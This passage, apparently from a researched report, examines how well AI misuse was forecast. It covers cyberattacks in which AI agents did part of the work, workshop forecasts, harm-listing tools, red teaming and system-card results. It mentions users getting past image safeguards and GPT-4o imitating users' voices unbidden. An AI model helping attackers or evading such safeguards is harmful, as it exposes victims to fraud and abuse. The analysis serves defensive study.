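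Confirmation by a second party is still unusual. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public catalogue, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026, but two or more independent publishers had reported only 57 of them. It grades 146 as confirmed, though a statement from the model's provider can be enough for that grade.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did part of the work itself |
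|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

These figures include voice and video fraud. They also count publications, so they rise when more companies look for abuse and write about it. The rising share of attacks that AI partly carried out is harder to explain by extra attention alone, although reporters may prefer such cases because they are new.

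### The forecast beside the record

Chen's group was right about both later dangers. Its warning about malware that rewrites itself had begun to come true by November 2025, when Google reported malware that changed while it ran. By 2026, the Russian group in Anthropic's report had agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it.

The prediction about logic flaws came true by May 2026. That month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a *zero-day*, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale. The flaw was an unsafe assumption in the program's logic, which ordinary scanners are not designed to find. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model, because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google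 inferred this from the code's style, but the kind of flaw closely matches the 2021 prediction.

| Judgement in 2021 or 2022 | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Codex gives malware writers little help | An unskilled seller offered ransomware made with Claude | January 2025 |
| Better models could help malware rewrite itself | Malware used AI to change while running | reported November 2025 |
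| Better models will excel at finding logic flaws | Criminals prepared an attack on an unknown logic flaw, probably with AI | reported May 2026 |
| Codex cannot design software with many parts | One hacker built a complete search engine for stolen data with Claude | spring 2026 |
| Unusual volumes of use may reveal abuse | Sustained activity exposed the espionage campaign | September 2025 |

The judgements about Codex's limits applied to the 2021 model, and nothing in the later record contradicts them. They no longer held for coding assistants in general by January 2025 at the latest, three and a half years after the paper. Neither group had said what test result should lead a developer to withdraw the reassurance, so readers could not tell when it no longer applied.

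Both groups also concentrated on code that a model would write and a person would then use, and gave much less attention to a model that would carry out the attack itself. Yet their advice about monitoring the volume of requests was better suited to catching an attack by a model than the misuse they had tested for. A criminal who wants one piece of ransomware can get it with fairly few requests, which may look like ordinary programming work, while an agent inside a network can make thousands.

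OpenAI's researchers did better on the four tests of anticipation than ElevenLabs appears to have done with cloned voices. They named the misuse, tied it to their own product and recommended specific safeguards. They were weaker on likelihood, because they did not estimate how common the misuse would become or how soon.

### What capability tests measured

In one of the 2021 tests, Chen's group compared Codex with static analysis tools and found no case in which the model did better. Google Threat Intelligence Group made a similar comparison in May 2026 and judged that the best models had become good at finding the logic flaws that scanners miss, though they still struggled with large companies' complicated access rules. A developer who had repeated the 2021 test on each new model could have seen this skill improve.

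Most attackers, however, did not need to find unknown flaws. Anthropic found that none of the operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched machines and deceptive emails. AI reduced the labour, as the earlier cost model would predict, and made it worth attacking organisations that had been too small or too unusual to bother with.

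Tests of skill also miss much of what makes an attacker dangerous. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Just over two-thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This was so common that it did little to identify the most dangerous users, who stood out instead for how they combined models and tools into a working operation. The software for this often comes from outside the AI developer. The espionage group relied mainly on standard, freely available security tools and wrote its own software chiefly to connect them to Claude, so a test of the model alone would have missed what those tools and that software added.

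An old model can also become more dangerous after its release, when somebody publishes a better agent framework. All the cyber cases in the September 2026 report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no such activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. A developer that tests only its newest model before launch will miss new uses of its older ones.

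Laboratory results can also exaggerate the danger. A practice target may have no security staff to notice an attack, and Google's analysts found that current attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, leaving traces that make them easier to catch. A simple pass mark might also hide the burden of false successes, such as those in the espionage case. A more useful forecast would estimate how much money and human attention each successful break-in requires on a defended network, since these determine whether the crime is profitable.

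Tests and expert judgement together seem to have predicted the direction of change much better than its speed. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had expected these abilities to keep developing but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale.

### The same skill in defence

Models that can help criminals find security flaws can also help software owners find and repair them. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to look for flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them automatically. After discovering the criminals' zero-day, Google worked with the software's maker to close the hole, which may have prevented the attack. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. A blanket refusal to discuss security flaws would hinder this defensive work, which is one reason some developers instead restrict access to the models that are best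 at finding flaws.

Timing still favors attackers. A patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and publishing it shows attackers where to look for the flaw. Suppose a company takes 14 days to install a patch and attackers take 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The company is protected with six days to spare. If AI agents cut the attackers' time to one day, the same company is exposed for 13 days. AI that finds more flaws will help only if the company can also install patches faster.

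The number of attacks is also rising. According to Markovic, Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The count does not show how many involved AI. Defenders must also sort through many machine-written exploits that don't work.

Attackers have turned to tools built for penetration testers. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these tools, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, healthcare, energy and other sectors. The same month, the security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of its testing tool, CyberStrikeAI, because attackers were using it. The Hacker News reported in *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) that independent copies were still available.

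## Forecasting misuse before release

ThreatBook acted only after attackers had started using its tool. A misuse forecast is supposed to inform such decisions earlier, while the developer can still change the product. Developers and researchers have four main ways to forecast misuse.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert workshop | specialists from several fields, a set of technologies and a time limit | a list of threats, sometimes ranked |
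| Written scenario | one threat and an imagined setting | a story in which every step of the crime has to work |
| Threat modelling | a product and one kind of offender | the steps the offender must complete, and the places to stop him |
| Harm-listing software | a short description of a product | suggested uses, people affected and harms |

A workshop pools knowledge that no single profession has, since police officers know how frauds work and engineers know what software will soon be able to do. But the participants read the same news, so they may all worry about the same kinds of misuse.

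To write a scenario, a person has to work out how each step of a crime leads to the next. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes an imagined attack in which a bomber sends a cleaning robot into a ministry's car park. The robot follows the ministry's own robots inside, sweeps corridors with them, and explodes when it reaches the finance minister. The story shows that nobody checks whether a robot of the right brand belongs in the building, a weakness that a list might miss. But the details that make a story convincing also make it less likely to come true. If a crime depends on five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 3% chance of working.

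Threat modelling starts from what the offender wants. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a propagandist using a language model needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience that will believe it. Each need suggests a different safeguard, often from a different organisation. For example, the model's developer can restrict access, but only a social network can make its account holders prove that they are people.

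### Counting hits and misses

Precision and recall measure two ways a forecast can go wrong. *Precision* is the share of forecast misuses that happened, and *recall* is the share of actual misuses that somebody had forecast. Suppose a team lists 20 misuses before a launch, and over the next two years people misuse the product in 10 ways, 8 of which were on the list. The forecast's precision is 40% (8 of 20), and its recall is 80% (8 of 10).

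precision = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%

recall = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

Twelve of the misuses the team predicted did not occur, and it missed two that did. The team could have raised its recall to 100% by listing 200 misuses that included all ten that occurred, but its precision would then have fallen to 5%. A manager with the budget for three safeguards would not have known which three to build.

Both measures count a rare misuse and a common one equally. If the ten misuses led to 1,000 incidents and the two surprises accounted for 700 of them, the team foresaw 80% of the kinds of misuse but only 30% of the incidents. Vague forecasts are also easier to get right. A team that wrote "fraud" could claim a hit for almost any scam, which it couldn't do if it had written "calls to grandparents in a grandchild's cloned voice".

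Forecasts that give probabilities can be scored more finely. One common method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For a misuse that happened, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81.

Scoring a forecast also requires a record of what people did. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They found the cases through a manual search and a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used the software's ordinary capabilities rather than attacking the software, and most cases required little technical skill. The most common aims were to influence public opinion (about 27%), make money from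 products and services (21%) and commit scams and fraud (18%). Harassment accounted for about 6%.

Those shares describe reported cases, which may differ a good deal from what happened. Marchal and colleagues warn that covert operations and less noticeable harms may be missing. A fake photograph of a schoolgirl, for example, is less likely to make the news than a fake video of a president. How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is checked. Cyberattacks made up only about 1% of the cases Marchal and colleagues counted, so a forecast of AI-assisted hacking would have looked poor in March 2024 but good by late 2026, after reports of such attacks had multiplied.

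### The Oxford scenarios

The 2018 forecast began with a workshop that Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin chaired at Oxford in February 2017. Specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and small groups then discussed threats and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical. The organisers drafted the text from notes and further research, and sent it to everyone who attended.

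They considered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. They argued mainly on economic grounds that AI would let more people carry out familiar attacks, at a faster rate and against victims who had not previously been worth the effort. They also expected, as Carlini's group did seven years later, that AI would ease the trade-off between crude and tailored attacks.

Several of the group's specific scenarios came true. It warned that criminals would use synthetic speech to impersonate people, and Symantec reported three such frauds in 2019. It described fake videos of state leaders, and in 2022 a crude one appeared to show Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. It suggested that chatbots might one day pose as another person in a video chat, and by 2024 the Hong Kong romance ring was showing victims a false face on video calls. It also imagined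 criminals using software to estimate each victim's wealth and willingness to pay, much as the extortionist who used Claude Code did in 2025.

The timing is harder to judge. If we treat the five-year limit as a deadline, it passed in February 2023, before the romance ring's arrest, the extortion campaign and the first known criminal use of AI to find an unknown software flaw. But Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might never become possible, and they gave no probabilities. They quoted one prediction with a date, from a survey at the security conference Black Hat, where 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That prediction is also hard to check, because a successful attack may leave no sign of whether a person or an AI system carried it out.

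The worst omission was the harm to people whose faces were swapped into pornographic videos. Reddit users began sharing such videos in late 2017, while the group was writing. Brundage and colleagues mentioned the videos in a discussion of politics, as an early sign that people might stop trusting video as evidence, but none of their scenarios was about the people whose faces were used. In Marchal and colleagues' data, sexual images of adults made without consent appear more than 20 times, and in half of those instances the aim was to make money, for instance through paid undressing services.

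The robot bomber can't be scored against the same data, which covers only software that generates text, sound, pictures and code.

### The London ranking

In February 2019, University College London held a two-day workshop on AI and future crime, where the organisers asked the participants for a ranking. The 31 participants were 14 academics, 10 people from police, defence and government, and 7 from private companies. They looked up to 15 years ahead.

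Working in groups of four to six, they judged each crime on four scales: the harm to victims or society, the criminal's profit, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to defeat. For each scale, a group placed sticky notes on a grid with seven columns. The outer columns had room for only one crime each and the middle column for four, so the groups had to decide which crimes stood out. The organisers averaged the results, adjusted the four scales to the same average and spread, and combined them:

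severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

To rank high, a crime therefore had to be both feasible and damaging. For example, a hypothetical crime might score +1.0 for achievability and +1.5 for difficulty of defeat, but −1.5 for harm and +0.2 for profit. The two sums are 2.5 and −1.3, and its severity is the lower of the two, −1.3. It would rank near the bottom even though it is very easy to commit and very hard to stop.

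Impersonation by audio and video ranked first. Participants imagined criminals video-calling elderly parents and posing as their children to get money, which is close to what later happened by telephone. The others in the top group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Phishing and fake news have since become well-documented uses of AI. The blackmail forecast matches later events less clearly, because participants mostly pictured criminals searching people's private data for secrets, while the extortionist of 2025 threatened organisations with the release of stolen files.

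Two of the lower ratings look wrong. The participants put fooling face recognition in the middle group because they expected it to enable fairly small crimes, but the Shanghai invoice fraud came to light two years later. They put AI-assisted stalking near the bottom. They recognised that it could devastate a victim, but each offence targeted one person and they saw no meaningful way to do it at scale. Sexual images made without consent were not ranked as a separate crime.

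That reasoning about scale would have led the participants to misjudge nudification. They asked whether one criminal could attack thousands of people, and gave less weight to the possibility that thousands of users would each target someone they knew or a stranger whose photograph they had seen. Grok's account flooded X with nudified images without any single user having to make large numbers of them.

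Recent news also affected the results. The organisers acknowledged that worries about election interference and disinformation had shaped the discussion, and a story about a new fake-text generator broke during the workshop. The grid could not correct for this, because it only compared crimes with one another and did not estimate how often any of them would happen.

### The forecast about propaganda

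The third forecast was narrower, covering only the use of language models in propaganda. In October 2021 OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together 30 specialists in disinformation, AI and policy. Goldstein and colleagues published their conclusions in January 2023. They expected language models to lead more people to produce propaganda, help firms that sell it, increase its volume, make existing methods cheaper and create new ones, such as chatbots that argue with one person at a time. They also expected messages to become more persuasive and harder to detect, since investigators often caught campaigns by spotting the same text posted from many accounts, and models could vary the wording.

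They supported the prediction about cost with a simple model. Suppose a propagandist pays workers *w* dollars an hour and wants *n* posts. A worker can write *H* posts an hour or review *R* machine-written ones. Each machine-written post costs *c* to produce, and a share *p* of them are usable. Then

cost with human writers = n × w ÷ H

cost with a model = (n ÷ p) × (c + w ÷ R)

When *c* is close to zero, the model is cheaper if R ÷ H is greater than 1 ÷ p. If one draft in five is usable, the model saves money if a worker can review more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. At a hypothetical wage of $15 an hour, a worker who writes 10 posts an hour costs $1.50 per post. If the same worker can review 100 drafts an hour and needs to read five to find a usable one, each usable post costs $0.75.

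The group had high confidence that propagandists would find language models useful, and events support that. Influencing opinion was the most common aim in Marchal and colleagues' data. The people involved were varied, as predicted, and included party staff, state-backed groups and a Philadelphia sheriff's consultants, who invented favourable news stories for her campaign website. A few campaigns used AI callers to hold tailored conversations with voters, one of the new methods on Goldstein's list.

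But most of this activity involved faking people or evidence rather than mass-producing text. Of the 66 uses of AI tactics that Marchal and colleagues linked to opinion manipulation, 20 were impersonations, 14 were falsified evidence, 12 were invented personas and 12 altered a real person's likeness. Only five involved automated production at scale, and two involved tailoring messages to an audience. Across all aims, impersonation relied mainly on sound and video. Goldstein and colleagues had left these out of their forecast because researchers had studied text less. That was a sensible reason to focus on text, but it meant that their forecast covered only part of the problem.

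These figures do not refute the prediction about scale, because the group also predicted that machine-written propaganda would be harder to discover. If it was right about that, journalists would find few examples. Testing a forecast of hard-to-detect misuse requires evidence from outside the news, such as the logs of the companies whose models propagandists use.

The group also listed open questions, including when easy-to-use text generators would become publicly available. In summarizing the situation in 2022, it wrote that no free online tool could generate state-of-the-art text at scale. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months before the forecast appeared.

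### What OpenAI prepared for and what it met

A developer can compare the misuse it feared with the misuse in its own logs. OpenAI did this in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), whose first-named author, Miles Brundage, had co-chaired the Oxford workshop five years earlier.

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, a general-purpose text model, in June 2020, and later offered Codex. Based on its own and others' research, it expected people to use GPT-3 to produce misleading political content and Codex to produce malware. It wrote its customer rules and built its first abuse-detection systems with those risks in mind.

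OpenAI went on to stop hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some were producing spam for dubious medical products, and others were role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI acknowledged that it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common other kinds would be. It had therefore partly failed two of the four tests, naming the misuse and rating its likelihood.

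A wrong forecast of misuse can lead developers to choose an ineffective safeguard. OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could write at once because people who ran earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of long-form writing and found that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies. It came to believe that short posts might be the greater risk, because they could spread misleading content or make it look popular. The limits would also have hindered honest customers who wanted long documents.

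OpenAI had based its idea of a propagandist on people who worked without the software. Long articles used to be slow and expensive to write, which is partly why investigators associated them with serious campaigns. Once software could write them cheaply, length was no longer a good sign of bad intent.

The medical spam is easy to explain in hindsight. Someone selling a worthless remedy already had a product and a way to reach customers, and needed only cheaper text, whereas a covert political campaign also needs a sponsor, convincing accounts and months of upkeep. A threat modeller might have predicted the spam quickly by considering people who already bought or wrote large amounts of bad text before considering foreign governments. Racist role-play would have been harder to predict this way because it makes no money. A list of things people do for amusement with any new tool that responds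 to them would have been a better guide.

Because OpenAI had not anticipated some kinds of misuse, it had no clear policy on them and took longer to deal with them. Standard academic tests of language models were little help because they left out some types of output that OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse, such as erotic content. OpenAI therefore built its own classifiers for erotica, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

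OpenAI had designed its detection around politics and malware, so its choice of where to look probably does not explain why it found so much else. It may still have missed a well-run influence operation. OpenAI published no counts of each kind of misuse, so nobody outside the company can calculate the precision or recall of its forecast. Its fear about malware was more early than wrong, since criminals were selling malware written with a coding assistant by January 2025.

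### Attacks that are possible but do not pay

Many misuses that experts correctly judge to be feasible never become common. For example, if someone's bank password is his dog's name, and the dog's name is on his Facebook page, a thief can get into the account. Most people with weak passwords still get through the year unharmed, although security specialists often assume that a person is only as safe as his weakest defence.

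A thief who attacks in bulk has to make money across everyone he tries. Suppose it costs $0.50 to find out the name of one person's dog and try it as a password. A thief who does this to a million people spends $500,000. If the name opens one account in 1,000, he gets into 1,000 accounts. If the banks stop nine out of ten of the transfers he attempts, he completes 100 thefts. At $2,000 each, they bring in $200,000, so he loses $300,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how an attack can lose money overall even though 100 of its targets were profitable to rob.

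The thief can't target only those 100 people, because he finds out who they are only after paying to investigate everyone. Customers who use their dog's name as a password are therefore protected by the many who don't, and by the bank's checks on transfers. A workshop participant who thinks about one victim at a time will see an easy crime and overestimate how often it will occur.

Criminals may also ignore a profitable new attack if a familiar one earns more for the same effort. The intruders in Anthropic's 2026 report relied on familiar techniques even though they had AI agents to help them.

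A fall in cost can reverse the result, as it did for the invented phone scam. If an AI agent cuts the cost of finding and trying each dog's name to $0.05, the thief spends $50,000, takes the same $200,000 and makes a $150,000 profit. A list of technical weaknesses would have looked the same before and after the agent's release, because the weak passwords already existed.

Like the earlier cost model, this reasoning applies only to crimes committed for money. Forecasters using it would rightly have lowered their estimates for many elaborate frauds, but they would also have dismissed the racist role-play on GPT-3 and much of the image undressing on X.

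### Software that lists possible harms

Many product teams use a checklist rather than hold a two-day workshop with the police. In *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) tell teams to list specific harmful or inappropriate uses of a model at the planning stage, before any technical work. A team can do this in an afternoon, but the quality of the list depends on what the team thinks of. When *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) reviewed formal questionnaires of this type, researchers had done little to test whether such exercises work.

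Newer tools use language models to suggest possible harms. AHA!, an early example, takes a description of a planned system and generates short examples of how it might harm different groups of people. According to *RiskLens* (2026), these examples are meant to help people think about the effects of system failures. But a voice cloner can help a fraudster without failing, by producing a perfect copy of someone's voice. AHA!'s developers evaluated it by interviewing responsible AI researchers. Such interviews can show whether specialists find the examples useful, but not whether the harms later occur.

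Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, *Farsight*, 2024) works inside the program where a developer is building an AI application. When the developer types instructions for an English-to-French translator, for example, Farsight converts them into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, compares it with the lists for news articles in the AI Incident Database, and displays the closest matches. A language model then suggests ways people might use the translator, whom each use could affect, and what harm might follow. The suggestions appear in a branching diagram that the developer can edit or extend.

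The developers first worked with 10 Google employees who wrote such instructions. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing them, but none of the six without it said so. When the ten rated possible features out of five, AI-generated use cases averaged 4.1, related incidents 3.3 and a feed of the latest incidents 2.4. People apparently preferred help in imagining their own product's uses over reading about incidents at other companies, although ten colleagues are too few to be sure.

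In a later study of 42 people, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. They also found it more useful than existing resources and said they thought more about end users and indirect effects. This is decent evidence that the tool helps people find more harms, but it doesn't establish that they find more misuse, because "harm" here includes mistranslations, bias and lost jobs as well as deliberate abuse. The study also didn't test whether the harms people listed were likely, and Wang and colleagues note that Farsight doesn't help users prevent them.

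Misuse has a small place in some of the later methods too. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes the instructions for a tool that asks a language model for one specific risk at a time, in under ten words. The model must assign each risk to one of six categories, which include "Malicious Uses" and environmental and economic harm. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) used 774 examples of AI systems to build a method for spotting dangerous ideas before development. They reasonably left out deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography and identity theft, because they were studying systems that perform worse than their task requires. A team that used the method as its only check would still overlook misuse of a product that works as designed.

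Better labels would make these lists easier to score. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sorts 1,901 AI incidents and the risks that companies disclose into the same categories. It also records whether a company is describing harm from its own AI, from AI used by others such as attackers, or from AI in general. This distinction matches the third test of anticipation, because a company that warns investors about deepfakes in general hasn't necessarily considered whether its own photo editor will produce them.

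A developer could test whether a harm-listing tool helps teams predict misuse in particular by giving two teams the same unreleased product and only one of them the tool. Both teams would list the abuses they expected and estimate the probability of each. A year after launch, the developer could compare the lists with its abuse logs, which outsiders cannot see.

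## Red teaming and what testers miss

A list of expected abuses is guesswork until somebody tries them on the product. Red teaming lets a developer do that before the public can.

### A red-team exercise from start to finish

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI works with outside testers. The same steps would suit a hypothetical photo editor that changes pictures based on the user's description.

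The company's staff choose the first harms to test because they have seen the early results and know what the model can newly do. They write each harm as a question about what could go wrong, who would be harmed, and who would cause it. For the photo editor, they might ask whether a man could undress a colleague in a photo, or whether a customer could add a crack to a photo of an intact plate. Outside testers then add harms that the staff overlooked.

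Whom a developer should recruit depends on the harms it chooses to test for. OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences and cybersecurity when it tested GPT-4, a text model, and misinformation and bias when it tested the image generator DALL·E 3. Testing the photo editor requires somebody who helps victims of image abuse and somebody who investigates false insurance claims, as well as people good at getting around filters.

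Testers may start on an early version of the model without safeguards, which shows what it can do while there is still time to change it. Some of those findings will be out of date by launch. Testing a later version shows whether the safeguards hold. Testers can automate their tests if they have access through an API, and using the ordinary app lets them see what a customer would see.

For each finding, a tester records the request, the result, the type of harm and a risk rating, such as low, medium or high, with the reason for it. Staff then compare the result with company policy. If no policy covers it, they have to write one or decide how the model should behave. For example, editing a colleague's photograph to show them in a bikini counts as a failure only if the company has decided that it should.

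The developer then retrains the model, adds a filter or narrows the feature, and repeats the troublesome requests to see whether the fix worked. Testers of DALL·E 3 found gaps in the safeguards against misleading pictures, sexual images and images of self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more requests based on the testers' own, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote the bad ones before DALL·E 3 drew anything. A company can run such a test on every new version, but because the test consists of variations on what people have already tried, it can't reveal a kind of abuse that none of them thought of.

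Red teaming by people is expensive, and it can harm the testers, who have to think like abusers and look at the resulting material. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that a detailed account of a weakness can help offenders. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep many findings private, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how thorough the testing was.

### The model and the product around it

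A refusal in testing shows how the model behaves, but the same refusal may be right in one product and wrong in another. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives the example of the words "I will kill you", which might be fine in a story but not in a chatbot for children. In case studies from the Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body, Microsoft said it was necessary to test finished applications with their safeguards in place. It added that its weekly rounds of exploratory testing did not replace large-scale measurement.

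A finished photo editor includes the rules about who may upload or edit a picture and the places where the result appears. A tester who asked Grok in a private window to put a clothed woman in a bikini would have seen one sexualised picture, but not the public humiliation that the same request could cause if made in a reply to her post on X. To find that problem, a team would have needed one account to post a photograph, another to alter it, and a third to try to get the altered version removed.

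In some cases, OpenAI has tested its products under conditions closer to real use. In the last phase of testing GPT-4o, a model that can listen and speak, 65 testers used its voice mode in the iPhone app. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, about a video model with its own social app, covers comments, profiles and messages as well as videos. The rules it describes forbid using another person's likeness without permission. But a few dozen testers can't reproduce the behavior of millions of users, where one famous person's joke can change what other users ask for by the next morning.

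### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Copilot Designer, Microsoft's tool for making pictures from written descriptions, ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, tested it and warned the company in December 2023 that it produced violent and sexual images, according to Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes*. Some of these images appeared even when the user had no bad intent. In *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, O'Brien (2024) quotes Jones's complaint that the words "car accident" alone sometimes produced a sexually objectified woman.

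Microsoft first told Jones to take his findings to OpenAI, which he did. He also posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, then deleted it when Microsoft's lawyers demanded it. O'Brien dates the post to December, while Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* dates it to January. Jones also wrote to US senators in January.

That same month, sexualised AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. Jones had already warned about sexual images, but this does not prove that a fault he reported produced the pictures of Swift. To show that, an investigator would have to establish which tool made them and whether Jones's tests had covered the same weakness.

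On 6 March 2024, a Microsoft engineer wrote to the head of the FTC and to Microsoft's board about Copilot's image creator. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reports that he said he had repeatedly urged the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and that the company had refused. Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns, appreciated his testing, and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels".

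Jones told O'Brien that the underlying problem was in DALL·E 3, but that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the faults he had found in Copilot Designer. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed many of them without waiting for OpenAI to change the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several layers of safeguards, some of them specific to ChatGPT, so another company's product built on the same model would not necessarily have the same protection.

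In a later revision of the GPT-4 card, OpenAI thanks Jones for being the first to point out publicly that GPT-4 was inconsistent about which image requests it refused. The original testers could hardly have caught this, because the card didn't cover image functions and OpenAI connected DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT about half a year after GPT-4's launch.

### System cards and later misuse

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for faults in DALL·E 2, an earlier image generator. One of their main suggestions, which OpenAI followed, was to give only trusted users access at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). The model's card listed risks including harassment, bullying and exploitation, according to Fawzi's summary in *DALL·E 2*. Testers also got sexually explicit pictures past the filters, which OpenAI strengthened before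 release. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes how the system also rejected uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures.

These measures made DALL·E 2 a poor tool for undressing people, but a few months later abusers had an easier one in Stable Diffusion, which was released with open weights. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist, told KQED that it had no guardrails at all and that his group got a copy running in about an hour. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) reported that OpenAI began to accept uploads of real faces in September 2022, saying it had built better ways to detect misuse. The testers had recognised the danger to real people, but they could only advise the company that had invited them, and the nudification trade grew largely by using models that anyone could download.

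OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. The cybersecurity specialists among them found it poor at turning a known flaw into a working attack, but good at writing phishing emails once they gave it some background on the target. OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious requests and expanded its monitoring. By the company's measure, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer forbidden requests.

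The judgement about hacking soon went out of date, like the earlier one about Codex, because it described one model and not its successors. By June 2026 a beginner was breaking into companies with the help of OpenAI's later coding agent. Some of the testing was behind the product even at the time, since the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money, never had access to the final version.

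The GPT-4 card reports that most testers had advanced education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. Few such people would think to test whether a model can advertise a worthless medicine, yet OpenAI had already seen GPT-3 used for spam promoting dubious medical products. OpenAI also did not ask the testers who examined weapons risks how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 for that purpose. Their findings could help name a misuse, the first of the four tests, but not rate its likelihood.

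Between March and June 2024, more than 100 outside testers tried GPT-4o's voice functions for OpenAI, according to the company's *GPT-4o System Card*. They came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. They found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice without being asked. This is good evidence for letting testers explore freely, because a team working through a list of expected abuses could easily have missed the problem. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and built a check to detect any other voice.

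That fix kept GPT-4o from supplying the copied voice in a family-emergency scam, but fraudsters could still get one from services such as Speechify. A preset voice is also enough for some frauds, because a caller posing as a bank's security department doesn't need to sound like anyone the victim knows.

GPT-4o's image function followed in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) lists among its new abilities making photorealistic pictures, transforming uploaded images and rendering text reliably. A shop could use all three to make an advertisement, and an employee could use them to forge a restaurant receipt. In December 2025, WIRED reported that Reddit users had got around ChatGPT's safeguards to edit pictures of people into bikinis. ChatGPT was by then running this function or its successor.

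OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) includes more numbers than its predecessors. It warns that greater realism could make sexual and political fakes of real people more convincing. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and an AI grader judged the results. In the slower "thinking" mode, the model reasons and can search the web before it generates an image.

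| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke OpenAI's policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Policy-breaking images that safeguards caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Policy-breaking images that safeguards missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Share of all images that OpenAI counts as safe | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The two modes look equally safe in the last row, but for different reasons. Thinking mode turned more of the bad requests into harmless pictures, but the safeguards missed one in eight of the forbidden pictures it did produce, compared with about one in 25 in standard mode. If users found a way to make thinking mode produce forbidden pictures more often, they would face weaker safeguards than in standard mode.

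Five months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) used Images 2.0 as its baseline and put that model's failure rate at 1.64%, nearly double the 0.9% in the model's own card. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Harder prompts or different grading could account for it, and either would show how much the failure rate depends on the test. The two new models had failure rates of 1.09% and 1.41%, but OpenAI says none of the differences in unsafe images shown to users was statistically significant. For sexual images, the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52% in the better model, but that could mean as few as four failures dropping to one.

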